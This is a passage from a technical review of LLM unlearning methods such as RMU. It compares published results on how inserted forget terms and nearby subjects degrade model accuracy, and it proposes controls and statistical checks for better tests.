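| Qwen3-8B, RMU-LAT | 72.9 → 71.9 | 58.6 → 54.7 | 23.9% | 2.9 |

RMU's reduction rate is worst on Qwen3-8B, but most of that loss comes from the unlearning itself. RMU cut the model's ordinary MMLU score by 15.6 points, and inserting the term cut it by only 1.8 more. That small drop does not show that newer models are less sensitive to forget terms, because RMU worked poorly on this model. It left the biology score at 36.3, well above chance, despite the large loss on MMLU. Better settings might produce a model with a higher MMLU score and a stronger reaction to the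 term.

Dang and colleagues found much larger drops on two other models. With RMU, Llama-3-8B scored 60.3 on ordinary MMLU and 34.4 with the term, and Mistral-7B fell from 58.2 to 27.2. They don't report the two base models' scores on the altered questions, so neither measure can be calculated. Still, drops of 26 and 31 points are far larger than any change the swap caused in the base versions of Zephyr-7B and Qwen3-8B.

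Zephyr-7B is a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, and Dang and colleagues used the same layer, $c$ and retain weight for both. The score with the term was still 20 points lower on Mistral-7B, so a good result on one model is poor evidence about another, even a closely related one.

### Why the results for Zephyr-7B disagree

Four teams have run an insertion test on Zephyr-7B trained with RMU, and their results differ widely. The scores for Thaker and colleagues are estimates, assuming their 28% figure is in percentage points.

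| Study | Inserted term | MMLU | With the term | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaker and colleagues | SARS-CoV-2 | about 57 | about 29 | 28 |
| Hu and colleagues | random, from a list | 61.0 | 49.7 | 11.3 |
| Dang and colleagues | SARS-CoV-2 (or -19) | 56.8 | 47.3 | 9.5 |
| Ling and colleagues | as in Dang and colleagues | 56.5 | 52.6 | 3.9 |

Reading the 28% as a true percentage would shrink the first drop to about 16 points, which is still the largest.

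The filter for "EXCEPT" and "NOT" cannot explain much of the difference between Thaker et al.'s results and Dang et al.'s. Dang et al. do not mention using one, but the filter removes less than 2% of MMLU. Even if inserting the term made the model get all of those questions wrong, accuracy would change by less than two points.

Differences between training runs probably explain some of the difference in scores. RMU draws its target direction at random, and developers can train for different numbers of steps. Ling and colleagues followed Dang and colleagues' procedure and still got a score about five points higher with the term inserted. Part of that gap must come from the test, because the base model, which had not undergone unlearning, also scored 1.3 points higher in Ling and colleagues' version.

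An unlucky training run less convincingly explains Thaker and colleagues' result, because their RMU-LAT model also did unusually badly. It scored below 25, while Ling and colleagues' RMU-LAT models averaged 46.7. Since both methods scored roughly 20 points lower, the cause may be how Thaker and colleagues presented the questions.

One possibility is worked examples, which testers often put before a multiple-choice question to show the format. Dang and colleagues used none, and Thaker and colleagues do not say whether they used any. If they did, and the examples also contained "SARS-CoV-2", the term would have appeared several times in the prompt. This is only a guess, but a tester could easily check it by running one model on one set of questions with and without worked examples. The altered questions and an RMU version of Zephyr-7B are both public.

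In these studies, every RMU version of Zephyr-7B became less accurate when a hazardous term was inserted, and both teams that tested latent adversarial training found that it made the drop larger. But RMU does not always cause a drop of the same size, so none of the four figures is a reliable forecast for another model.

### Answers in sentences

Most users want sentences rather than a multiple-choice letter, and a model can fail at one task and not the other. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a small test of written replies, using ten harmless questions that contained the forget term "Challenger". When the word was capitalised, an RMU model replied to all ten with gibberish, which the paper attributes to a learned filter for the capitalised form. JensUn, a method that trains the model to answer "No idea", put a stray "No" into six of the ten replies, and into two when the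 word was in lower case.

Ling and colleagues give a similar example. An RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but when they put a preface with words such as "biosecurity" in front of the same question, the model wrote "This is a saaaa". The RMU-LAT model produced a string of slashes and short words.

Models also wrote out answers to 500 perturbed MMLU questions. Each answer was scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording appears in the same order as in a reference answer. RMU scored 15.3 and the base model 15.0, so this measure shows no harm. But the base model's score is so low that the measure could easily miss damage.

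A second measure, the log-probability that the model assigns to the full correct answer, fell from −3.5 in the base model to −8.3 with RMU. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became about 120 times less probable on average. With RMU-LAT, the log-probability fell to −39.8, and the ROUGE-L score also fell, to 9.9.

### Prompts that mix two questions

Another test puts a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt. Thaker and colleagues did this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, a tester can train a comparison model that has never seen the ones to be forgotten, which is rarely possible with real knowledge.

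In one pair, the first question is about an author born in Kazakhstan whom the model should have forgotten, and the second is about an author born in Ghana whom it should still know. The comparison model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as a good unlearned model should. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors replied only that it was not sure it could help. ECO, the classifier-based method, named both authors correctly, so it failed to forget the first.

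Across many pairs, the refusal-trained model and ECO both answered the retain question much worse than when it appeared alone, usually because they refused the whole prompt. A model that had unlearned by gradient ascent was more stable, but its answers were worse even on the retain question alone. None of these methods works on activations, so the TOFU pairs are not evidence about RMU.

Hu and colleagues extended the idea to WMDP by joining open-ended versions of its questions to college-level questions on subjects such as mathematics and astronomy. They measured how much of the base model's answer to the college-level question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. For gradient ascent with a KL retain term, the overlap fell from 0.29 when the college-level question stood alone to 0.08 when it followed a WMDP question.

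Hu and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the base model, so the size of this effect is uncertain. In their printed example, a question about norovirus precedes one about Euler's theorem in number theory. Even the base model words the theorem differently in the joint prompt, so it too would lose overlap with its earlier answer. They acknowledge that the measure is far from perfect, and they did not run these joint prompts on RMU.

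Dang and colleagues' experiment with BBC news articles from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, shows why the base model has to be tested the same way. The base model scored 64.2 after harmless examples and 51.8 after forget-set examples, a drop of 12.4 points without any unlearning. The RMU model's score with $c = 100$ dropped by only 4 points. Someone who tested only the RMU model might blame unlearning for those 4 points, although the base model lost about three times as much.

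The 64.2 may be an error, because Dang and colleagues print the same number for the base model's knowledge of the forget set, and models barely changed by unlearning scored between 52 and 56 after harmless examples. If the base model's true score was about 55, the base model lost roughly 3 points, nearly as much as the RMU model. Even if 64.2 is correct, the RMU model's drop is not evidence that it reacts to forget terms.

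Ling and colleagues did include the base model when they placed a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The added question lowered the base Zephyr-7B's score from 58.1 to 55.9. The RMU version fell from 56.5 to 29.5, a loss 24.8 points larger than the base model's, and the RMU-LAT version fell to 24.5. On Qwen3-8B, the extra loss with RMU was 12.9 points, compared with 1.8 points from a single inserted term.

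The developer wants the model to react to the WMDP question. The damage is that the reaction continues into the next question, as one would expect from the RMU loss. A user who asks one question about a dangerous pathogen could therefore get bad answers to later, unrelated questions in the same conversation.

### Controls for a careful test

Running the base model on the same prompts is the most important control, but it cannot show whether the forget term has a special effect, because any odd phrase among the options might distract a model. The swap helped the base model, Zephyr-7B, less than one might expect. It deletes the option the model had chosen in a third of the questions the model used to get wrong, or about 14 in every 100 questions overall. If the model then picked at random among the three remaining plausible options, its accuracy would rise by nearly 5 points. Dang and colleagues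 measured a gain of 1.4 points and Ling and colleagues a gain of 3.0, so the odd option may distract even the base model.

A tester should therefore repeat the test with neutral technical terms of similar length and rarity, such as the name of a mineral or a harmless enzyme. The four insertion studies do not report this comparison for single terms. Ling and colleagues come closest. They placed short cues before the same MMLU question, one harmless and one close to a hazardous topic, and measured how far each cue moved the unlearned model's scores for the four answer letters from the base model's. On Zephyr-7B, the hazard-related cue moved the scores further than the harmless one, by an average of 1.4 units with RMU and 2.5 with RMU-LAT. This is good evidence that the content of the cue matters. Accuracy with the hazard-related cue was 50.2% for RMU and 53.1% for the base model, so a clear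 shift in the scores need not change many answers.

The position of the term may also matter. A language model reads from left to right, so a term in option A can disturb its processing of all the later options, while a term in option D can affect only what follows it. The testers put the term in a wrong option chosen at random, so their data already cover every position, but they report only averages. They could split the results by letter without any new runs. Putting the term in the question itself, or in an unrelated sentence several paragraphs earlier, would help show whether the reaction fades with distance.

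Real documents often contain more than one forget term. Hu and colleagues' benchmark allows a tester to replace several wrong options at once, but they published results only for replacing one. Dang and colleagues tested longer phrases from the forget set, which differs from adding separate terms because a longer phrase also contains more of the hazardous subject matter. Testing several separate terms could show whether each one adds to the damage or the first causes most of it.

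Recording which option the model chooses would also be useful, because different kinds of failure can produce the same accuracy. If the model often picks the inserted term, the term has become attractive as an answer. If its wrong answers are spread over all the options, the term has more likely disrupted the model's processing of the whole question. If it always chooses the same letter, that would point to a third kind of failure.

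Finally, the tester should read some of the model's written answers, because multiple-choice accuracy can stay high even when those answers are poor. With output-based methods on WMDP, Hu and colleagues found little or no drop in multiple-choice accuracy after inserting a hazardous term. In their open-ended tests, NPO with a KL retain term produced answers to plain retain questions with a perplexity of 447, compared with 1.4 for the base model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here the base model, and a value that high usually means the text is close to nonsense.

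## Telling a reaction to words from a reaction to subject matter

Insertion tests show that a forget term can disrupt a harmless question, but they don't show how much of RMU's forgetting depends on vocabulary. The model may have learned to react to certain words, to the subject in which those words usually appear, or to both. A model that reacts to words gives bad replies to someone who pastes in a letter that mentions SARS-CoV-2, while one that reacts to subject matter gives them to a nursing student who asks about flu in everyday language.

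A model can infer a text's subject only from its words, so reactions to words and to subject matter overlap. A tester can separate them by changing either the words or the subject and keeping the other fixed. The reaction depended on the subject if it disappears when the same word has a harmless meaning, and on the vocabulary if it disappears when the same meaning is expressed in different words.

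### Four kinds of prompt

A prompt may or may not contain a forget term, and its meaning may or may not be hazardous. This gives four combinations, and three kinds of model would react to them as follows:

| Prompt | Word detector | Topic detector | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget term, harmless meaning | full reaction | none | partial reaction |
| Hazardous meaning, no forget term | none | full reaction | partial reaction |
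| Both | full reaction | full reaction | full reaction |
| Neither | none | none | none |

These are the three models from the two-weight example. They differ only in the top two rows, which RMU's training data rarely cover.

Another model fits the training data equally well. It reacts only when a forget term and a hazardous meaning occur together, which adds a third weight to the example:

$$
\text{shift} = w_p\,p + w_h\,h + w_{ph}\,p\,h .
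$$

If $w_{ph} = s$ and the other weights are zero, the shift is $s$ on forget texts and zero on all other texts. This model would suit ordinary users well because harmless prompts would not disturb it.

The insertion tests are evidence against this model and the pure topic detector, because neither would react to a stray term in a geography question. The word detector and the mixture both react to a stray term, though the mixture reacts less strongly. A prompt with a hazardous meaning but no forget term would separate these two more clearly, because only the mixture would react to it.

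### An ordinary word as the trigger

A geography question that names a virus still involves some hazardous subject matter, so a bad reply could be a reaction to either the word or the subject. The ten harmless questions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* largely avoid this problem because "Challenger" is an ordinary word and the questions did not ask about the space shuttle disaster that the models had unlearned. RMU's gibberish replies to the capitalised versions are good evidence of a reaction to the word itself, though ten questions make a small test.

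Other methods failed differently on the same questions. Two of NPO's replies brought in unrelated facts about the shuttle disaster, so the word seems to have triggered recall of the subject the model was supposed to forget. GradDiff, which trains a model away from its original outputs on the forget set, gave poor replies whether or not the word was capitalized, which looks more like general damage.

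The benchmark also includes reworded versions of its harmless questions. Comparing each question with its reworded version would measure the effect of the wording while the meaning stays roughly the same.

### Which phrases do the most harm

Dang and colleagues tested whether some phrases from the WMDP forget sets disrupt a model more than others. They took two-word phrases and measured how typical each one was of the document it came from. For this they used Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of a phrase $g$ to its document $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

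$$
\text{similarity}(g, d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}(g)\cdot\mathbf{e}(d)}{\|\mathbf{e}(g)\|\,\|\mathbf{e}(d)\|}
$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ stands for the Sentence-BERT vector. A score near 1 means that the phrase and the document point in almost the same direction.

The researchers chose the ten phrases with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest and ten near the average, then put them into wrong options in MMLU questions. The more typical a phrase was of its document, the less accurate the unlearned models became.

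In a paper on coronaviruses, "viral spike" would probably score high and "were then" would score low. This result is consistent with a word detector that reacts to vocabulary missing from the retain set, because "were then" is common in Wikipedia and the retain loss should protect it. The result is equally consistent with a topic detector, because "viral spike" is also more specific to the subject.

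A better comparison would use phrases that are equally rare in the retain set but differ in their similarity to the hazardous text. For example, a tester could insert the name of a pathogen into a harmless prompt, then swap it for the brand name of a laboratory centrifuge. If only the pathogen's name worsened the model's answers, rarity alone could not explain the reaction.

### What longer phrases add

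Dang and colleagues repeated the test with phrases of 2, 4, 8 and 16 words, using the ten most typical phrases from each document. These are the MMLU scores for five of the nine methods they tested:

| Method | No phrase | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words | 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.0 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 41.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.6 | 49.3 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 39.8 |
| RSV | 56.3 | 53.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 | 43.7 |
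| DPO+KL | 53.7 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 35.9 |
| NPO+KL | 55.8 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 29.6 | 31.2 |

All three activation-based methods do steadily worse as the phrase gets longer. DPO+KL, which works on output probabilities, does too, so the pattern is not limited to activation-level unlearning. NPO+KL is already at chance with two words, so it cannot drop further.

A topic detector and a word detector would both produce this decline, because sixteen words from a virology paper reveal more about its subject than two do, and they usually contain more forget terms.

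A rough calculation shows how far counting words can explain the RMU scores. Suppose that each inserted word has the same independent chance of setting off the reaction, and that the model guesses at random once this happens. If $r$ is the chance that one word leaves the model undisturbed, accuracy with $n$ words is

$$
25 + 32\,r^{\,n},
$$

where 32 is the gap between RMU's ordinary score and chance. The two-word result gives $r \approx 0.93$. The formula then predicts 49.0 for four words, 43.0 for eight and 35.1 for sixteen. The first two predictions are within two points of the measured scores, but the measured score for sixteen words is 41.8, so long phrases do much less harm than the number of words would suggest.

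One explanation is that long phrases contain a larger share of ordinary words such as "of" and "the". Another is that the model identifies the subject after a few words, so later words add little. The second explanation would fit Łucki and colleagues' comparison of RMU to a step function that switches on once the model detects a hazardous concept. Average accuracy could still decline smoothly, because longer phrases would trigger the step in more of the questions.

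The choice of words seems to matter at least as much as their number. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, inserting the single name SARS-CoV-2 lowered RMU's score to 47.3, well below the score for typical two-word phrases and slightly below the score for four-word phrases. The comparison is inexact because the RMU scores without insertions differ slightly between the two experiments, which suggests separate training runs.

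The table has no row for the base model, so the 15-point drop with sixteen words may not be entirely due to unlearning. A sixteen-word option stands out among short ones and might lead any model to choose it or make other mistakes. But replacing a wrong option with something irrelevant usually helps the base model a little, which would make the effect of unlearning larger than 15 points.

Two more controls would help separate a reaction to words from a reaction to subject matter. Shuffling a sixteen-word phrase would keep its vocabulary but destroy much of its meaning. A word detector should do about as badly on the shuffled phrase as on the original, while a topic detector might do better. A tester could also surround one forget term with fifteen ordinary words to see whether length matters when the number of forget terms stays at one.

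### Unlearning from thirty articles

Another way to study the question is to vary the training data. RMU normally trains on only the first 600 articles of the biology forget set. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how many of those articles it needs. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with randomly drawn articles and averaged the results over five draws.

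| Articles | Passes through the articles | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| 600 | 1 | 30.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 20 | 28.0 | 56.7 |

Thirty articles, or 5% of the usual set, matched the full set. Even six articles gave a similar result after more than 70 passes. Choosing the articles more carefully worked little better than choosing them at random.

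Pal and colleagues stress that small sets need more passes, but in each case in the table the model processes 600 articles, counting repeats. The amount of training is therefore the same, and the difference is in the variety of the text. Thirty articles can hardly contain the answers to all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, so the model must be reacting to something the articles and questions have in common, which could be vocabulary or the general field.

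### Training on keywords alone

To find out what the articles and questions share, Pal and colleagues asked o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to pick out every word related to chemistry, biology or disease. They deleted all the other words, kept the keywords in their original order and trained RMU on these lists for 300 passes.

Training on the keyword lists produced most, but not all, of the unlearning effect on WMDP-Bio. When Pal and colleagues gave the keyword-trained model a forget-set passage about vaccines to continue, it wrote a string of "were" and "and". The models trained on complete articles also wrote nonsense. Pal and colleagues conclude that a few influential words may account for most of the unlearning.

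The experiment gives strong evidence that RMU doesn't require training on hazardous statements, because training on lists of nouns, which contain no instructions, still lowers the model's score on hazardous questions.

It is weaker evidence that individual words are the trigger, because a list containing "pathogen", "penicillin" and "Escherichia coli" identifies its subject about as clearly as a paragraph does. The instructions to o1 were also broad, so the lists contain general medical vocabulary as well as the names of dangerous agents. If these words are triggers, many ordinary questions about health will contain one.

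A useful control would be to train on each article with its keywords masked. Pal and colleagues instructed o1 to copy the text with an asterisk in place of each keyword, so they had the material for this. If RMU worked nearly as well on the masked copies, the style of research papers could be an important cue. If it failed, the case that keywords are the main cue would be much stronger.

Another measurement by Pal and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the model reacts to a fixed list of trigger words. A random 5% of the 600 articles contains only about 14% of the keywords found in the full set. A model trained on that 5% never trained on the other 86% of the keywords, yet it forgot as much as a model trained on all the articles. Pal and colleagues emphasise that the sample's share of the keywords is larger than its share of the articles, which may help explain why small sets work.

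The missing keywords may be too rare to appear much in the test questions. If they do appear there, the reaction must spread from the words used in training to related words. A word detector that reacts to most of a field's vocabulary is hard to distinguish from a topic detector.

Pal and colleagues measured forgetting on WMDP questions, which generally combine technical vocabulary with hazardous subject matter. They measured retained ability with MMLU, simple arithmetic and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They did not test harmless prompts that contain the keywords. A keyword-trained model would be useful for an insertion test because its training left out the surrounding sentences. If it reacted to stray terms as strongly as an ordinary RMU model, those sentences would seem to matter little to the reaction.

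### Evidence against a purely lexical reading

The effects of some unlearning methods depend heavily on the form of the training text. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, studied models that had unlearned facts about famous people. Training a model to refuse questions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% for multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent lowered it by 49% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% for multiple-choice questions. The model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, which the training had not made less likely.

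Ye and colleagues did not test RMU. Its forgetting carries over from research papers to multiple-choice questions, so it depends less on format or on particular output words. It could still be a reaction to words in the prompt, because the papers and the questions share much of their vocabulary.

The more direct test is to ask a hazardous question without the usual terms. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU models on hazardous questions reworded in various ways. The models' scores sometimes rose but stayed well below the base model's. This suggests that RMU models react to both words and subject matter rather than to words alone, although a reworded question may still contain some forget terms.

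Removing the biology and cybersecurity directions that RMU added to Zephyr_RMU closes about 71% of its gap with the base model on WMDP-Bio and about 45% on WMDP-Cyber. With the scores Li and colleagues reported, the remaining 29% and 55% both come to about 9 percentage points, because the total gap was smaller on WMDP-Cyber, where the base model had less knowledge to lose.

If a forget term only triggered noise and left the model otherwise intact, removing the noise should close the whole gap. The remaining gap may mean that RMU also causes a deeper kind of forgetting, in which neurons that once supplied biological knowledge now add noise instead. Removing the noise would not restore that knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the estimated directions are inexact and some noise remains.

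Dang and colleagues later brought an RMU model's biology score back almost to the base model's level, which suggests that most of the knowledge had survived.

This dispute is about how much knowledge RMU destroys, and words could trigger the reaction whatever the answer. A neuron that responds to the word "virus" could lose its useful output just as easily as one that responds to virology in general. The answer still matters for harmless prompts because, if the knowledge is intact, preventing the reaction could be enough to restore a correct answer.

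### Where tests on harmless prompts are missing

Two of the four combinations involve a hazardous meaning, so no harmless prompt belongs to them. The nearest harmless equivalent is a question from a neighbouring field, such as ordinary medicine. With that substitution, the evidence for RMU is uneven:

| Harmless prompt | Example | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forget term, unrelated subject | a geography question with SARS-CoV-2 as a wrong option | insertion tests by four teams, and the "Challenger" questions |
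| Neighbouring subject, no forget term | why colds spread more in winter | no separate measurement |
| Forget term and neighbouring subject | how vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 work | MMLU virology and college biology, but mixed with questions that lack forget terms |
| Neither | a question about algebra | most of MMLU, and simple arithmetic |

The question about colds is the most important gap, because it would show whether the subject alone can disturb the model. Łucki and colleagues' hand-washing example comes close, but it contains the word "bacteria".

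A tester could get a first estimate from existing questions by dividing the MMLU questions on virology and biology into those with and without forget terms, then comparing the base and unlearned models on each group. The groups would be small. The questions without technical terms might also be easier, so the tester should match the groups by how often the base model answers correctly.

A cleaner experiment would use a model that has unlearned a harmless subject, such as the Challenger disaster. The tester could ask about the disaster with and without naming it, and ask unrelated questions with and without the name, all without writing any dangerous prompts.

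## Measuring the loss of neighbouring science and ordinary skills

Harmless questions about virology or computer security are close to the forget set and share much of its vocabulary. Li and colleagues tested the base and unlearned models on four neighbouring MMLU subjects: college biology and virology for the biology forget set, and college computer science and computer security for the cybersecurity forget set.

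### Four subjects close to the forget set

These are Zephyr-7B's scores before and after RMU, in per cent. The last column converts each fall into a number of questions.

| MMLU subject | Questions | Base model | RMU | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 52.4 | 25.9 | 44 |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 20 |
| College biology | 144 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 7 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 1 |

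RMU reduced the model's accuracy in virology to the level of guessing and halved its lead over guessing in computer security. Accuracy in the two broader subjects changed little, probably because few of their questions concern viruses or break-ins.

The first version of the method showed the same pattern. It removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security that Li and colleagues had meant to keep, and they wrote that it "unlearns too much".

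### Why the overall score hides the loss

The test portion of MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If each one counts equally, the fall in virology changes the overall score by

$$
26.5 \times \frac{166}{14{,}000} \approx 0.3 \text{ points}.
$$

The model gives 72 fewer correct answers across the four subjects. Its overall score falls by one point, or about 140 answers, so roughly half of the total loss comes from subjects that contain less than 4% of the questions. Developers should therefore report the neighbouring subjects separately from the average.

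### How far a subject score can vary by chance

Subject scores are noisier than the overall score because they rest on few questions. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the examiners had drawn different questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.
$$

With 100 questions and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The one-point fall in college computer science is a single question, too small to distinguish from sampling error.

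A comparison of two models has two such errors, and if they are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. In virology this is 5.2 points, so the fall of 26.5 points is about five standard errors and can't plausibly be chance. The 20-point fall in computer security is nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence of a loss, though its true size could be from about 6 to 34 points. The fall of 4.9 points in college biology is less than one standard error.

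This calculation is too cautious, because both models answered the same questions. A better one counts the questions on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the base model answered correctly and $c$ the number that only the unlearned model answered correctly. Then

$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.
$$

In college biology, the unlearned model had a net loss of seven correct answers ($b - c = 7$). If it lost seven and gained none, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the fall would probably be real. If it lost 20 and gained 13, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the fall could easily be due to chance. The published percentages fit both cases, so a tester should save the answer to every question.

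A tester who has only the overall scores from before and after unlearning would need about 800 questions for a five-point drop to reach two standard errors. MMLU's computer security subject has about 100.

None of these errors includes the variation between training runs. Doshi and Stickland found that RMU's results varied significantly between saved copies of a model, even with the same settings. Confirming a small difference between two methods on one subject therefore requires several runs of each method as well as more questions.

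### The same subjects on other models

Dang and colleagues drew real questions close to the forget sets from college biology and computer security. Their RMU versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did much worse on both subjects than Li and colleagues' Zephyr-7B.

| Model after RMU | MMLU | College biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
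| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 25.0 | 33.0 |

Mistral-7B scores higher overall than Zephyr-7B, but its college biology score is exactly what guessing would give. Both models' computer security scores are also within two standard errors of chance.

The models almost certainly scored far higher before unlearning. Doshi and Stickland measured the chat version of Llama-3-8B at 69.6% across MMLU's biology subjects before unlearning. If its college biology score was similar, RMU lowered that score by about 35 points. Zephyr-7B, which is closely related to Mistral-7B, started at 68.1% in college biology, so Mistral-7B probably lost around 40 points.

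The overall scores barely show this. *Beyond Forgetting* lists base MMLU scores of 59.6 for Mistral-7B and 63.8 for the chat version of Llama-3-8B, so the overall losses would be about 1.4 and 3.5 points respectively.

The small loss in college biology on Zephyr-7B therefore does not reliably predict the loss on other models. Settings that suit Zephyr-7B may have been too strong for Mistral-7B. A developer who copies published settings should retest the neighbouring subjects, even when the MMLU score looks good.

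### Ordinary skills

Most ordinary skills have little to do with viruses or hacking. Dang and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on eight common benchmarks before and after unlearning. The last column shows results for the output-based method DPO+MSE for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | RMU | DPO+MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 38.5 | 38.6 | 34.2 |
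| ToxiGen | recognising toxic statements | 45.2 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| WinoGrande | working out what a word refers to | 72.3 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 66.1 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible continuation | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| ARC Easy | school science | 81.2 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 57.0 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

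RMU changed no score by more than 0.8 points. ARC, the school science test, includes some elementary biology, so its results suggest that this knowledge survives on this model. The tests can detect damage, since DPO+MSE lost 9.4 points on CommonsenseQA.

These benchmarks are all multiple-choice. Doshi and Stickland added two measures that are not: MT-Bench and the unlearned model's own perplexity on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The table gives the perplexities of models that had unlearned WMDP material. LLMU is an older method that uses gradient ascent to make a model less likely to produce the forget text.

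| Model | Base model | RMU | LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.90 | 8.49 | 30,300 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.7 |

RMU did far less damage than LLMU, especially on Zephyr-7B. LLMU also cut Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 65.1 to 51.2 and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17.

Doshi and Stickland adjusted the settings for each combination of model and method until a checkpoint scored below 20% on the unlearning questions, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, they instead used the model that Li and colleagues had released. The thresholds ruled out the most damaged models, so the results are little help in judging the effects of carelessly chosen settings.

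Perplexity also has the same weakness as the MMLU average. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, the rise from 7.90 to 8.49 means that the log-probability of each token fell by an average of

$$
\ln(8.49/7.90) \approx 0.07.
$$

The loss might be spread thinly over all the text, in which case a user would barely notice it. It might also be confined to the 1% of tokens that follow a forget term, which would make those tokens about 1,300 times less probable on average and ruin some pages. A tester could distinguish the two cases by calculating perplexity for each page and reading the pages where it increased most.

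### Removing a whole subject

Doshi and Stickland also trained models to forget all of biology. The forget set was Wikipedia articles from biology categories and their subcategories, and the retain set was articles from randomly chosen categories outside biology. They left irrelevant articles, such as biographies of biologists, in the forget set to see how well the methods worked on noisy data.

This experiment uses MMLU's biology questions to measure the intended forgetting, so the other MMLU subjects serve as the harmless neighbours. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on those subjects fell from 64.1% to 54.6% with RMU and to 60.7% with LLMU. RMU also raised the model's perplexity on web text from 13.6 to 38.6, compared with 16.5 when the same model unlearned WMDP material.

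RMU thus did more harm when the forget set was broader, and on MMLU it did worse than the method it had beaten on WMDP. It lost nearly ten points across the rest of MMLU. Some of those subjects may draw on biology, which would make part of the loss intended, but this overlap can't easily explain such a large drop, since most of the subjects, such as law and history, are far from biology.

The experiment also shows why the scoring method matters. The usual method compares only the letters A to D, so the model always has to choose one. Doshi and Stickland let the model produce any character and marked anything other than an option as wrong. Zephyr-7B with RMU then scored only 9.7% on biology, far below chance, but it was right 38.6% of the time when it picked an option. These figures imply that it picked an option for only about a quarter of the questions (9.7 / 38.6).

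The unlearning was meant to make the model fail this way on biology. But a stray character in reply to a harmless question is useless to the person asking, and a test that compares only the four answer letters would not detect it.

### A sentiment task that collapsed

*Beyond Forgetting* reports a more extreme case on a task far from the forget set. The researchers used a variant of RMU to make models unlearn the WMDP material, then asked the models to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Like RSV, this variant adds a vector to each forget text's activation. In the control runs, the vector pointed in a random direction.

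These are the results for Mistral-7B, in per cent. The column for neither label is what the paper calls "invalid prediction", abbreviated to IP.

| Reviews and model | Right label | Opposite label | Neither label | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, base model | 89.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| Positive, random direction | 6.1 | 0.7 | 93.2 | 51.3 |
| Negative, base model | 95.3 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 59.6 |
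| Negative, random direction | 93.9 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 55.9 |

The score fell from 89.8 to 6.1 seemingly because the model lost the ability to produce a usable answer, not because it forgot what a positive review is. The last columns show that it almost never gave the opposite label, and when it gave a valid one, it was right about 90% of the time, just like the base model.

The contrast between positive and negative reviews is probably misleading. The two unlearned models have different MMLU scores, so they come from separate training runs. The run tested on negative reviews might have handled positive ones equally well. The collapse also did not occur on Zephyr-7B, which labelled 91.6% of positive reviews correctly before unlearning and 93.5% afterwards.

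A chance resemblance between the random vector and the model's own direction for sentiment is an unlikely cause. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that in a space of $d$ dimensions, a random unit vector has a cosine similarity above $\epsilon$ in size with any given direction with probability at most

$$
2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right).
$$

This is about 1% for $d = 4{,}096$, as in Mistral-7B, and $\epsilon = 0.05$. A push along the sentiment direction would also be more likely to swap the labels than to remove them. Mistral-7B was never trained to follow instructions, so its ability to keep to the answer format may have been weak from the start, and a moderate disturbance could have been enough to break it.

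A developer might have suspected a problem from the low MMLU score of 51.3, but could not have identified it from that score, because another version of Mistral-7B scored 51.2 and gave an invalid answer to only 1.2% of the positive reviews. That version had unlearned toward a direction associated with negative sentiment.

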